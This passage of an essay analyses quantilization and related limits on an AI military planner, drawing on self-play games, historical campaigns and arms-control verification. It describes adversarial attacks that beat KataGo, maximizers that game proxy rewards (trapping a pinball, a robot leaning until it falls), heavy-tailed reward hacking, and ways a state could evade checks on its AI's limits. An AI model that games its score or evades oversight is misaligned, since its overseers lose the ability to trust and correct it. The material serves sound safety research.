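An AI strategist could have the same problem. If an imitation model's plans score one standard deviation below the staff's on average, a quantilizer that draws from it needs a q of about 0.38 just to match the staff. At that setting, the hidden cost can be up to 2.6 times that of the model's plans. An army that measured gains against its imitation model instead of real officers would overstate what the method achieved.

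### Games without partners

DORA, which trained without human data, did poorly in seven-player Diplomacy but reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. Self-play works better in a two-player game where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, because it can find a strategy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even against anyone, without knowing anything about how people play.

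With partners, no such strategy exists in general, because cooperation depends on shared conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that programs that learn to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not invent English, so they would be useless to an English-speaking partner.

In games without partners, programs that never saw a human game have done extremely well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and began by playing at random. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

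AI took longer to master games with hidden information, such as the board wargame Stratego, in which players can't see the identities of the enemy's pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reported a self-play program at the level of human experts. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) then spent a few thousand dollars on a program that played far better than the best humans, described in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the program won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It played a fixed strategy, so he could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that the system also beat top humans at other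 games, and suggests military maneuvers as a possible use.

Zhang and Sandholm (2026) announced the first superhuman program for a version of chess in which each player sees only part of the board.

The closest comparison between learning with and without human games comes from Generals.io, an online game in which two armies grow, spread across a grid and try to capture each other's general. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program through self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. Its only feedback was whether it had won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also beat an earlier program, which had started by imitating expert games, 22–1, with the one loss caused by a connection failure.

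This doesn't show that learning from humans made the earlier program weak, because the programs also used different neural networks and the new one's simulator could run thousands of times as fast. Straka and colleagues ran a cleaner test of another kind of human help, extra rewards for progress during the game. Programs with these rewards led those without them by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training and by 90 after 48 hours. The researchers suspect that the lead would shrink further with more training. Human help seems most valuable when computing is scarce.

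### Are superhuman moves unusual?

A program can beat every human using only moves that humans would consider. It might do so by choosing the best of several ordinary moves every time, where a person would sometimes choose the second or third best. Limiting the program to human moves would then weaken its play only a little. The limit would weaken its play a great deal if the program wins through moves that people would hardly ever make.

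A researcher could separate these explanations by barring a superhuman program from any move to which an imitation model assigns a probability below, say, one in a thousand, and measuring how much weaker the program becomes. The chess and Go results suggest that choosing well among ordinary moves improves play considerably, because even a modest search that favored human moves easily beat the imitation model. But the imitation model is a weak opponent, so those wins don't show how close the search came to superhuman play.

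A game can be unusual even if every move in it is ordinary. Suppose a strong player would choose each of a program's 40 moves half the time. That player would make all 40 in about one game in a trillion. For the ceiling to cover a whole campaign, a quantilizer has to treat the game as one decision, so it could almost never play like that. The programs in these games chose freely on every turn, so their strength is weak evidence of what a planner could achieve under such a ceiling.

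### How far the games resemble a war

A single engagement between two forces is fairly similar to Stratego or Generals.io, so a planner without human habits should find better moves there. A whole war is more like Diplomacy, where the programs that ignored human conventions did badly. It involves allies, neutral states and civilians, and even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding a nuclear exchange. Keeping to human plans therefore probably sacrifices less planning quality in a war than in a single engagement, provided that success in the war depends on how people react.

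War also lacks the exact rules that make self-play reliable. AlphaZero practiced on the same chess its opponents played. An AI strategist would have to practice in a simulation that may be wrong about how fast a road floods or when a garrison surrenders. Its most original plans could depend on those mistakes, while officers draw on experience from outside the simulation. Some of the simulated advantage an army gives up by excluding unusual plans would therefore not exist in a real war, though the games can't show how much.

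A tournament organized by Marine Corps University may provide better evidence about the strength of such planners. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that American service members and defense civilians will play an AI opponent in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The company Strategy Robot used methods from game theory to build the opponent, which adapts its courses of action during play. The human players get a language model that helps them study their past games.

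An easy win for the AI will suggest that officers' plans leave a lot of room for improvement in this kind of battle. It won't show whether the AI wins by choosing better among familiar plans or by finding new ones. The organizers could find out by running the same tournament with a second version of the AI, limited to courses of action that officers would plausibly write.

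## Would a limited planner lose to an unlimited rival?

The strategy games give some idea of how much a planner loses by staying close to human choices. In a war, the enemy can also study the limit and exploit it. An army that holds its AI strategist to human plans could therefore lose more than the difference in game scores suggests, especially if its enemy has no such limit.

### Why an enemy might welcome the limit

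Surprising plans often work because they are rare. In 1940 the French left the Ardennes, a region of hills and forest, to second-rate divisions. They expected to have time to bring up reinforcements while a large army made its way through. Officers on both sides of a war tend to dismiss the same plans for the same reasons, so the plans that a quantilizer gives little weight, because staffs seldom write them, may be the ones the enemy hasn't prepared for.

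An enemy could also estimate the base distribution. Many armed forces publish their doctrine, and an enemy could train an imitation model on it, draw thousands of plans and see which kinds never come up. If no staff would land troops on a certain coast, the quantilizer won't either, and the enemy can send that coast's garrison somewhere else.

A government facing defeat would be tempted to lower q, and would probably accept the higher ceiling on hidden cost that comes with it. Suppose its army will lose the war unless it finds a plan as good as the best 1 percent of its staff's plans. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the chance of drawing such a plan from one in ten to certainty, if the score is accurate, but it would also raise the ceiling tenfold.

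### The Ardennes, 1940

Germany's army high command first planned to attack France through central Belgium. In October 1939 Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of an army group, proposed putting the main effort further south, around Sedan. Franz Halder, the high command's chief of staff, rejected this and in late January got rid of Manstein by having him promoted to a command in the east. Two of Manstein's officers then reached Hitler through an aide, and Manstein presented the plan to Hitler at a breakfast in Berlin on 17 February, which Melvin describes in *Manstein and Sichelschnitt*. The high command issued a new version of its plan a week later.

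German staffs of the time rarely produced this plan, but Manstein's headquarters did recommend it. Hitler had suggested something similar in October, and Halder claimed after the war that he had considered Sedan even earlier. If many German staffs had planned the invasion independently that winter, perhaps one in twenty would have recommended the Ardennes, though one in fifty is also believable. If the share was one in twenty, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have chosen the plan up to half the time, and one with q = 0.05 could have chosen it every time. An army that counted only the high command's recommendations would have given the plan no weight.

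The score might have been a bigger obstacle. Most generals thought the plan much too risky, so a score based on their forecasts would have been low, and a maximizer using that score would have rejected the plan too. To choose it, the AI would have needed a better forecast of how the French would react.

The written plan also left out much of what made the attack decisive. Halder's version had the tanks wait for the infantry after crossing the river Meuse. Heinz Guderian and other tank commanders disobeyed and raced to the Channel, cutting the Allied armies in two. According to *Victory in the West 1940*, a Quarterly Review essay on the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser's account, Guderian's breakout gave the attack a momentum that nobody had calculated in advance. The victory therefore owed a lot to commanders in the field, and a limit on the planner would not have restricted them.

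The plan was also a gamble, because Germany committed all its armored units and Allied bombers could have thrown the columns in the forest into chaos. One success doesn't show that the plan was good on average.

### Inchon, 1950

In the summer of 1950, North Korean forces pushed the American and South Korean armies into a corner of the peninsula around Pusan. General Douglas MacArthur wanted to land troops far behind them at Inchon, the port for Seoul. The tide there rose and fell by more than thirty feet, so landing craft could cross the mudflats for only about three hours at a time. The marines would also have to climb seawalls in the middle of a city. According to Simmons's *Over the Seawall*, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it "the riskiest military proposal I ever heard of".

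Yet Inchon was an ordinary option for the staff. *Operation CHROMITE*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, reports that MacArthur's planners circulated three drafts in July, for landings at Inchon, at Kunsan further south and at Chumunjin on the east coast. They also considered Wonsan, Chinnampo and Haeju, and naval and Marine officers preferred Posung-Myon, about twenty miles south of Inchon. Inchon was therefore one of three drafts, or one of seven sites. The drafts aren't independent judgments, because MacArthur had told his planners to concentrate on Inchon, but a reasonable guess is that one staff in five would have picked it. At that rate, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could have chosen Inchon every time.

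Planners had good reason to rank Inchon highly, since most of the main roads and railways from the north ran through the area. The chief planner said that Seoul and Inchon "stood out like a sore thumb" for this reason. The staff objected more to the date than to the place. In late July it recommended waiting until 15 October because the troops meant for the landing were already fighting around Pusan, but MacArthur insisted on 15 September. If only a quarter of the staffs that chose Inchon had kept the September date, the full plan would have had a frequency of 5 percent, about the same as the Ardennes plan.

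The landing succeeded, and United Nations forces retook Seoul and advanced into North Korea. China then entered the war and drove them back. Pasquarette (2025), in *Inchon's Real Story*, sees the landing as tactical brilliance that masked "profound strategic incoherence". A score that ended with the recapture of Seoul would have left out the war with China.

### The Ardennes again, 1944

In late 1944 Hitler ordered another attack through the Ardennes, this time to seize Antwerp and trap the Allied forces in Belgium and the Netherlands. Field Marshal Walter Model and the other senior commanders involved thought Germany lacked the means. Model's staff wrote a smaller plan that stopped short of the Meuse, but Hitler insisted on Antwerp. The attack began on 16 December, never crossed the Meuse, and used up troops and tanks that Germany could not replace.

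If one staff in a hundred would have recommended trying to take Antwerp, a quantilizer would usually have attacked on a smaller scale. That might have failed too, but it would have risked less. The next table compares the three plans, using these guesses and assuming that the score ranked each one first.

| Plan | Rough share of staffs | Highest chance at q = 0.5 | At q = 0.1 | At q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
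| Ardennes, 1940 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Inchon, 1950 | 20% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Antwerp, 1944 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |

The doubters were wrong about the first two attacks and right about the third, but three famous cases can't show how often officers are right. People remember the Ardennes and Inchon because those attacks worked, and we usually can't know how the plans that staffs talked their commanders out of would have turned out.

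All three plans went ahead because a leader overruled senior officers. A limit on the AI wouldn't stop a commander from ordering an unusual plan they believed in, although the ceiling on hidden cost would no longer apply.

### Being hard to predict

A quantilizer's random choice gives it some protection against an enemy who has studied it. The five plans for the border province scored 45, 41, 36, 30 and 22. Suppose the enemy can prepare for one of them, lowering that plan's score by 20 points. The enemy knows how the army chooses but not how the random draw will come out, so it prepares for the most likely plan.

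| How the army chooses | Average score if the enemy is unprepared | Average score if the enemy prepares for the likeliest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the staff (q = 1) | 30 | 22 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 41 | 31 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 43 | 33 |
| Always the best plan | 45 | 25 |
| Best possible mixture | 41 | 34 |

Always choosing the best plan is now worse than quantilizing, because the army always chooses the river crossing and the enemy prepares for it. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.05 would likewise reduce the army's score from 33 to 25, because the river crossing alone fills the top 5 percent.

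But an unlimited planner can also choose at random. Its best mixture chooses each of the top three plans a third of the time, as a quantilizer would at q = 0.6 if staffs wrote all five plans equally often. The real staff writes some plans more often than others, so the quantilizer does worse by a point or more. An unlimited planner could also add plans that no staff would write. Randomness makes the limited army harder to predict than a naive maximizer, but gives it no advantage over a rival that also randomizes.

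It also helps only while the enemy can't see which plan was chosen. Once ships start loading or bridging equipment moves up to a river, the enemy can rule out some of the plans.

### Speed and execution

Much of what AI offers a headquarters doesn't depend on unusual plans. The AI tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments were far faster than people, and an army can get that speed while still choosing among human plans. Its troops may also carry out a familiar plan better, because they have trained for the river crossings and supply routes it uses.

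This is a strong answer when the rival plans without AI. It is weaker when both sides have AI, because neither then has an advantage in speed. Military Strategy Magazine predicts that sophisticated analysis will spread to many more organizations, including those that never had large staffs. Fast replanning also conflicts with a limit on the whole campaign, because an army that drew a new plan every hour would soon reach that limit.

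### Strong programs that lose to weak players

An unlimited planner may also have weaknesses that nobody has noticed. The best evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

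The attacker played Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a group of stones in a loop, then surrounding the loop while KataGo failed to detect the danger. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that programs like it learn rules of thumb from ordinary groups of stones and wrongly apply them to loops, which are very rare in their training games.

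*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first was training on examples of the attack, which KataGo's developers had already done. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defense. Look-ahead in the table measures how much the defender searches before each move.

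| Defense | Attacker | Defender's look-ahead | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added examples, December 2023 | New trick that doesn't use loops | 512 | 91% |
| Added examples, May 2024 | Larger loops | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
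| Different neural network | Loops | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the attackers took little computing. The one that won 91 percent of its games needed 6 percent as much as KataGo, and the one that won 81 percent needed less than 5 percent as much as the program it beat. The defenses did work against attacks that stayed the same, and more look-ahead helped in some cases. In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but nobody knows how to make such programs reliable in all of them.

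A wartime enemy would find this harder, because an army would keep its AI planner secret and change it often, whereas the researchers could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of their target. The risk is greater if the army builds its planner on a commercial model that the enemy can also buy, or if the enemy steals a copy.

A quantilizer could share these weaknesses, since it may rank plans with the same faulty score. But if people rarely make a particular mistake, a quantilizer with a moderate q will rarely make it either, even when the score ranks it first. A game has many chances to blunder, though, and no one appears to have tried these attacks on a quantilized Go program.

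An unlimited rival's plans would also cause unforeseen harm, but the rival might not suffer it. In the power-station example, the people who die are in the country under attack. If that is the limited army's country, the rival's lack of a limit makes the war worse for the limited side. The rival shares the harm mainly when its plan leads to something like a nuclear exchange, or leaves it governing a ruined country.

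### Why each side might loosen its limit

In a simple example, two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep a strict limit or loosen it. Loosening gives a state 3 points of military advantage and takes 3 from its rival. It also makes escalation more likely, which takes 2 points from each state. The first number in each cell of the table is A's result.

| | B keeps its limit | B loosens |
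|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limit | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| A loosens | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by loosening its limits, and the same is true for B. If both therefore loosen them, each ends up at −4, although both would have preferred to keep their limits and stay at 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, used the term for governments' position on military AI. The United States and China declined to sign the 2026 declaration of REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, although the United States had signed earlier declarations.

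The result depends on the numbers. If escalation takes 4 points from each state instead of 2, A gets −1 by loosening alone, which is worse than 0. If B has already loosened, A gets −8 by following and −7 by keeping its limit. Each state then does better with a strict limit even if its rival has none. In this example, loosening benefits a state only when the advantage it gains exceeds the harm it does to itself.

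Governments could easily misjudge that comparison, because the score includes the advantage but not the harm. An AI strategist that used its score to decide whether to loosen the limit would always favor loosening. But if staff scores follow a bell curve, lowering q brings diminishing gains, so even a purely self-interested state might stop well before q reached zero.

### Could a rival check the limit?

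States might keep their limits if each could verify that the other was doing the same. That would be hard, because q is one number in a program and the base distribution is built from secret plans.

An inspector with full access could easily tell a q of 0.1 from a q of 0.01. At 0.1, only one pick in ten should come from the best 1 percent of staff plans, so three such picks in a row would happen by chance one time in a thousand, while at 0.01 every pick would come from that 1 percent. But the inspector would have to see the plans and how the army scores them, which would reveal how it means to fight. The army could also show the inspector one program and use another, or change q after the inspector left.

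*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty told types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons the missiles gave off. It argues that AI has no equivalent, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network don't yet give conclusive evidence that experts would accept.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out more than 20 mechanisms for checking large-scale AI, including sensors on chips that track how much computing they do. These sensors might detect a very large search, but they couldn't measure q. A quantilizer that scores 1,000 plans and picks from the best 100 does almost exactly the same computing as a maximizer that scores them and takes the best. Any scheme would also face determined cheating, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements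 About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union differed on a complete ban on nuclear tests only over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance.

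A similar compromise for AI planning would ban acts that a rival can see, such as attacks on power grids or on the networks that control nuclear weapons. Compliance with the ban would be much easier to check than q. But the ban would cover only harms that the negotiators had listed, and quantilization is meant to protect against unlisted harms.

Negotiators would also have to agree on what q, the base distribution and a single decision mean, since an army that redraws ten times a day can keep to q = 0.1 and still have almost no limit. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, calls definitions and mechanics annoying but critical, and proposes that experts from different countries begin exchanging ideas on verification. Governments haven't agreed on even simpler terms. Their commitments on AI and nuclear weapons mostly promise human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but SIPRI,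 a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reports that each country understands "human control" differently. Such a promise also wouldn't restrict q, because a commander who chooses among three maximized plans still controls the decision.

For now, a state could verify its own limit more easily than its rival's. Inspectors with the right clearances could see the plans, test the planner's picks and report to the legislature without revealing anything to the enemy. That wouldn't reassure a rival, but it could stop a headquarters from quietly lowering q during a war.

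## Has quantilization worked in tests, and would another limit do better?

Researchers have tested quantilization directly only in small simulations, none involving military plans. It did much better than maximizing, but rarely better than copying people. Other ways to limit a planner have had more testing, mostly on language models. To compare them with quantilization, an army would need to know how much each method improves on the staff's plans and how much more likely it can make a ruinous one.

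### Tests in simple simulations

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an early test in a small grid. One square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while one, two or four other squares were worth 0.9 each. A standard learning program spent almost all its time on the false square. After a million steps, a quantilizing program had about the same displayed reward but a much higher true reward, though its results varied more.

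That test had no human examples to imitate. In 2019, Carey added them in three simulated tasks where the score differed from the true aim.

| Task | Human examples | Score | True aim | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Stay up and travel far | Leaned forward and fell over |
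| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Each quantilizer was a neural network that imitated only the highest-scoring fraction of the human examples. Over five training runs per setting, the quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true aim in all three tasks. But a network that imitated all the examples avoided the maximizer's mistakes too. A quantilizer clearly beat this plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with q at 0.01. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse.

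Hopper was a favorable case because the people who leaned further forward also tended to travel further, so the top-scoring examples were better ones. An army could expect the same benefit only if, among the plans its staffs write, the plans that score higher are also better. The successful setting also has a cost multiplier of 100, which few armies should accept for a war.

A shortage of examples may explain some of the weak results. With q at 0.01, a quantilizer has about 38 examples left in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network that learns from four games will probably play worse than one that learns from 380, even if those four games were the best.

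The results also provide little evidence about the guarantee. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball met the guarantee's conditions, and quantilization did not do especially well there. In Hopper, the program averaged the movements the network predicted instead of drawing one at random. The average of several human choices can be something no human would do. For example, if half of all staffs plan a route left around a lake and half plan one to the right, the average route goes through the water.

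Carey mentions one other success, from 2017, when a group working on planning independently arrived at the same method. The group ranked plans by how well a learned model of the world predicted they would turn out. An AI strategist would rank plans in much the same way, but the group did not analyze in much detail why the method worked. Nobody appears to have published a direct test with human examples since then.

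### What a KL penalty allows

The most common alternative is a penalty on KL divergence, which developers often use when they train language models on human feedback. A reward model trained on people's judgments scores the language model's answers, and training raises that score while penalizing the language model's average difference from its original version.

A quantilizer with q at 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 2.3 from the staff. Suppose an army allows another planner the same divergence, but lets it spend all of it on one rare plan. If staffs write that plan one time in a million, the planner can choose it 20 percent of the time, because

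0.2 × ln(200,000) + 0.8 × ln(0.8) ≈ 2.26.

The AI planner is now 200,000 times as likely as the staff to choose the plan. KL divergence uses only the logarithm of that number, about 12, and multiplies it by the AI's 20 percent chance of choosing the plan.

| How often staffs write the plan | Highest chance with a KL divergence of 2.3 | Highest chance with a quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 1% |
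| 1 in a million | 20% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 13% | 1 in 100 million |

The KL limit would have to be tightened to about 0.000014 to protect against the one-in-a-million plan as well as the quantilizer does. If the quality of staff plans follows a bell curve, a planner with that limit could improve on the staff by at most 0.005 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer.

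A penalized planner doesn't always use this freedom. As in the Diplomacy programs, it multiplies a plan's odds by e^(S/λ), where S is the plan's advantage in score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 5 points, a one-in-a-million plan has to outscore the others by about 62 points to have a 20 percent chance of being chosen. Such a lead is unlikely when scores can't go above 100. The danger is greater when scores have no upper limit and a few are enormous.

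### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail badly in that case. If the scores of the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed, there is another way of choosing outputs that has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

Suppose the scores of the staff's plans start at 1 point and become eight times rarer with each doubling, so that one plan in a trillion scores above 10,000. A planner could choose from those rare plans 1 percent of the time and copy the staff otherwise. Its average score would rise by at least 100 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.22. If it chose plans scoring above a million once in 10,000 choices, the average would rise by at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.003. If those high scores are forecasting errors, the army nearly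 always gets an ordinary staff plan and occasionally gets one of unknown quality.

Kwa and colleagues add that a KL divergence penalty on how often a planner reaches each situation has the same weakness as one on its actions.

Quantilization's ceiling on expected costs still holds when errors are heavy-tailed, but its gains can disappear. Kwa and colleagues also studied a planner that, like a quantilizer, picks at random from all options scoring above a cutoff. They assumed that errors were unrelated to true quality and had a much heavier tail than true quality did. As the cutoff rises, the average true quality of the chosen options falls back toward that of the original distribution, because the highest scores are almost entirely due to error.

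A simpler example shows the same thing. Suppose the true quality of staff plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The forecast is exact, except that it overrates one plan in a thousand by 100 points. The top tenth of plans by forecast is then actually about 17 points better than the staff's average, and the top hundredth is 24 points better. The top thousandth contains only overrated plans, so it is no better than the staff's average.

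Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random text, and also gave the larger one 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. Using their best example 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence.

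This is reassuring about those two models, but a war score could easily be different, because the sizes of wars are heavy-tailed and a ratio of enemy to friendly losses has no upper limit. Light tails are also not enough if errors depend on a plan's quality. If a forecast is exact for very good and very bad plans but unreliable for mediocre ones, its errors can still be large enough to rank mediocre plans at the top.

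An army could put an upper limit on the score, so that no error can inflate it much. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting a score can cause other problems. A stock-trading program, for example, has no reason to avoid huge losses if its rewards are limited in both directions. A war score would be safer with only an upper limit, so that a catastrophic defeat still counts as worse than an ordinary one.

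### Taking the best of n plans

Best-of-n sampling is simpler. The planner draws n plans from the staff's distribution and takes the one with the highest score, much as a commander picks from several plans. No plan becomes more than n times as likely as it was in the staff's distribution, so best-of-10 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q at 0.1.

The quantilizer gains more under that cap. If scores follow a bell curve, it gains 1.75 standard deviations, while best of 10 gains 1.54, because 35 percent of the time none of the ten draws comes from the staff's top tenth. Best-of-n needs about 16 draws to match the quantilizer, which raises its cap to 16.

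| Planner | Most it can multiply one plan's chance | KL divergence | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 1.75 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 |
| Best possible planner with the same KL divergence as the quantilizer | No limit | 2.3 | 2.15 |
| Drop the top 1%, then pick from the next 10% | 10 | 2.3 | 1.61 |

A quantilizer that draws only ten plans and keeps one is the same as best-of-10. With more computing power, best-of-n picks the top plan from a larger sample, while a quantilizer can draw more plans and still choose from the top tenth. The next table shows how much better the chosen plan really is than the staff's average, using the earlier forecast, which overrates one plan in a thousand by 100 points.

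| Plans drawn | Best of all of them | Random pick from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 23 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 17 |

With 10,000 draws, about ten plans are overrated, and best-of-n picks the best of those ten. Best-of-n would keep improving with far more draws, but only because every error in this example is the same size.

An army would do better with best-of-n if it knew to stop at about a hundred draws. But to know that, it would have to know how often the forecast is badly wrong, and each extra draw would make the score look better even if the plan were no better.

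Language models show a similar rise and fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small model answer each question up to 512 times and used a reward model to pick one answer. They also tried a correction they call caution, in which a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. An answer loses points if the prediction is poor, because that suggests the answer is unusual. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

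| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The second network had trained only on the school mathematics. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and taking the most typical answer worked best.

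Caution would help an AI strategist if harmful plans look unusual, but it would help less with a power-station plan written in ordinary staff language. It also leaves the cap at 512, because the planner still picks one of 512 draws.

How much best-of-n deteriorates depends on the score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, took the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to school mathematics questions. Compared with the language model's ordinary answers, accuracy was 5.6 percent lower when the smallest of four reward models scored the answers and 13.1 percent higher when the largest did. They prove that the damage from a badly chosen n can increase as n grows. They also point out that it may be impossible to know where the damage starts, especially for a single question, which is the same problem a commander planning a single war has.

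Their remedy is a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of how much likelier each option becomes. Under this penalty, the ratio of an option's new probability to its probability under the original model rises linearly with its score above a cutoff, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. If scores have an upper limit, so does this ratio. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the ratio capped at ten, a planner using the chi-squared penalty averages 93, compared with 95 for a quantilizer and 91 for best of 10. With the smallest reward model, the chi-squared penalty kept accuracy about level with the ordinary answers, and with the largest it did about as well as best-of-n.

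Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derived a top-fraction rule differently. Their planner incurs no penalty for making an answer up to M times as likely as it is under the original model. Probability beyond that limit is penalized at a rate equal to the full range of the score. The best solution is to pick at random from the top 1/M of answers, which is a quantilizer with q at 1/M, although they don't cite Taylor. They prove that its guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows.

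They also prove that best-of-n is close to optimal with a well-chosen n, and they expect it to remain the usual method. But they measure success by how often the chosen answer beats a typical one. A plan that starts a nuclear war would count as one lost comparison, the same as a plan that takes a day too long, so an army that cares about the size of the harm can't rely on this result.

Sriraman and Block ran no experiments. A first test would take little work, since Huang and colleagues have already generated about 20,000 answers per question, and researchers could apply the top-fraction rule to a set like that. The test would show whether quantilization prevents the decline in practice, but only for wrong answers, not for harms that the score leaves out.

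Researchers have proposed other corrections. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara and Uchibe, 2025) shows that certain penalties on best-of-n amount to planning against the worst errors the score could contain. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under common conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stricter. The paper uses this result to find how strictly to select, but its method needs examples whose true quality is known. An army could use past forecasts to correct for errors in predicting casualties or delays, but it has no such examples for harms that nobody recorded.

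### Discarding the top of the ranking

If the highest scores are often errors, an army might discard the plans that receive them. In the example with one overrated plan in a thousand, dropping the top thousandth and picking from the next hundredth raises true quality from 24 points to almost 27. If the forecast has no such errors, discarding the top plans only lowers quality, by 0.14 standard deviations when the army drops the top 1 percent and picks from the next 10 percent.

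Khalaf and colleagues tested a related idea on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They altered the scores so that, within the top 5 percent, worse answers scored higher. Best-of-n did well at first, then got worse as the number of draws grew. At about 50 draws and beyond, random selection that moderately favored higher scores earned about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n. This supports less greedy selection when the top scores are misleading, but the researchers made them misleading on purpose.

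Reading the top plans is better than discarding them unread. In a batch of 1,000, reviewers might find that the ten best all depend on the same assumption, such as that the enemy will surrender when its fuel runs out. They could then correct the forecast or remove every plan that relies on that assumption, including any ranked below the top ten. If they find nothing wrong, the army keeps its best plans.

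### Aiming for a set level of success

An aspiration-based planner aims for a chosen score instead of the highest one. This removes the incentive to search for ever more extreme plans, but it doesn't determine how the planner reaches its target.

If the army wants an average score of 40 from the five plans for the border province, a planner could choose the river crossing, which scores 45, 78 percent of the time, and the slow artillery campaign, which scores 22, the rest of the time. Staffs write the river crossing only 5 percent of the time, so this planner makes it almost 16 times as likely as they do. A quantilizer with q at about 0.24 also averages 40, but makes no plan more than 4.2 times as likely as staffs do. The earlier optimality proof shows that no other way of reaching that average has a lower cap.

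The army can therefore use the target to choose q. If a score of 40 is enough to win, the army has no reason to set q below the fraction of staff plans that score at least 40. But a fixed target can loosen the limit when a war is going badly. If only one staff plan in a hundred now scores at least 40, and the army accepts nothing lower, the AI becomes a hundred times as likely as the staff to choose each of those plans. The army would also need to set a minimum q and be willing to miss the target.

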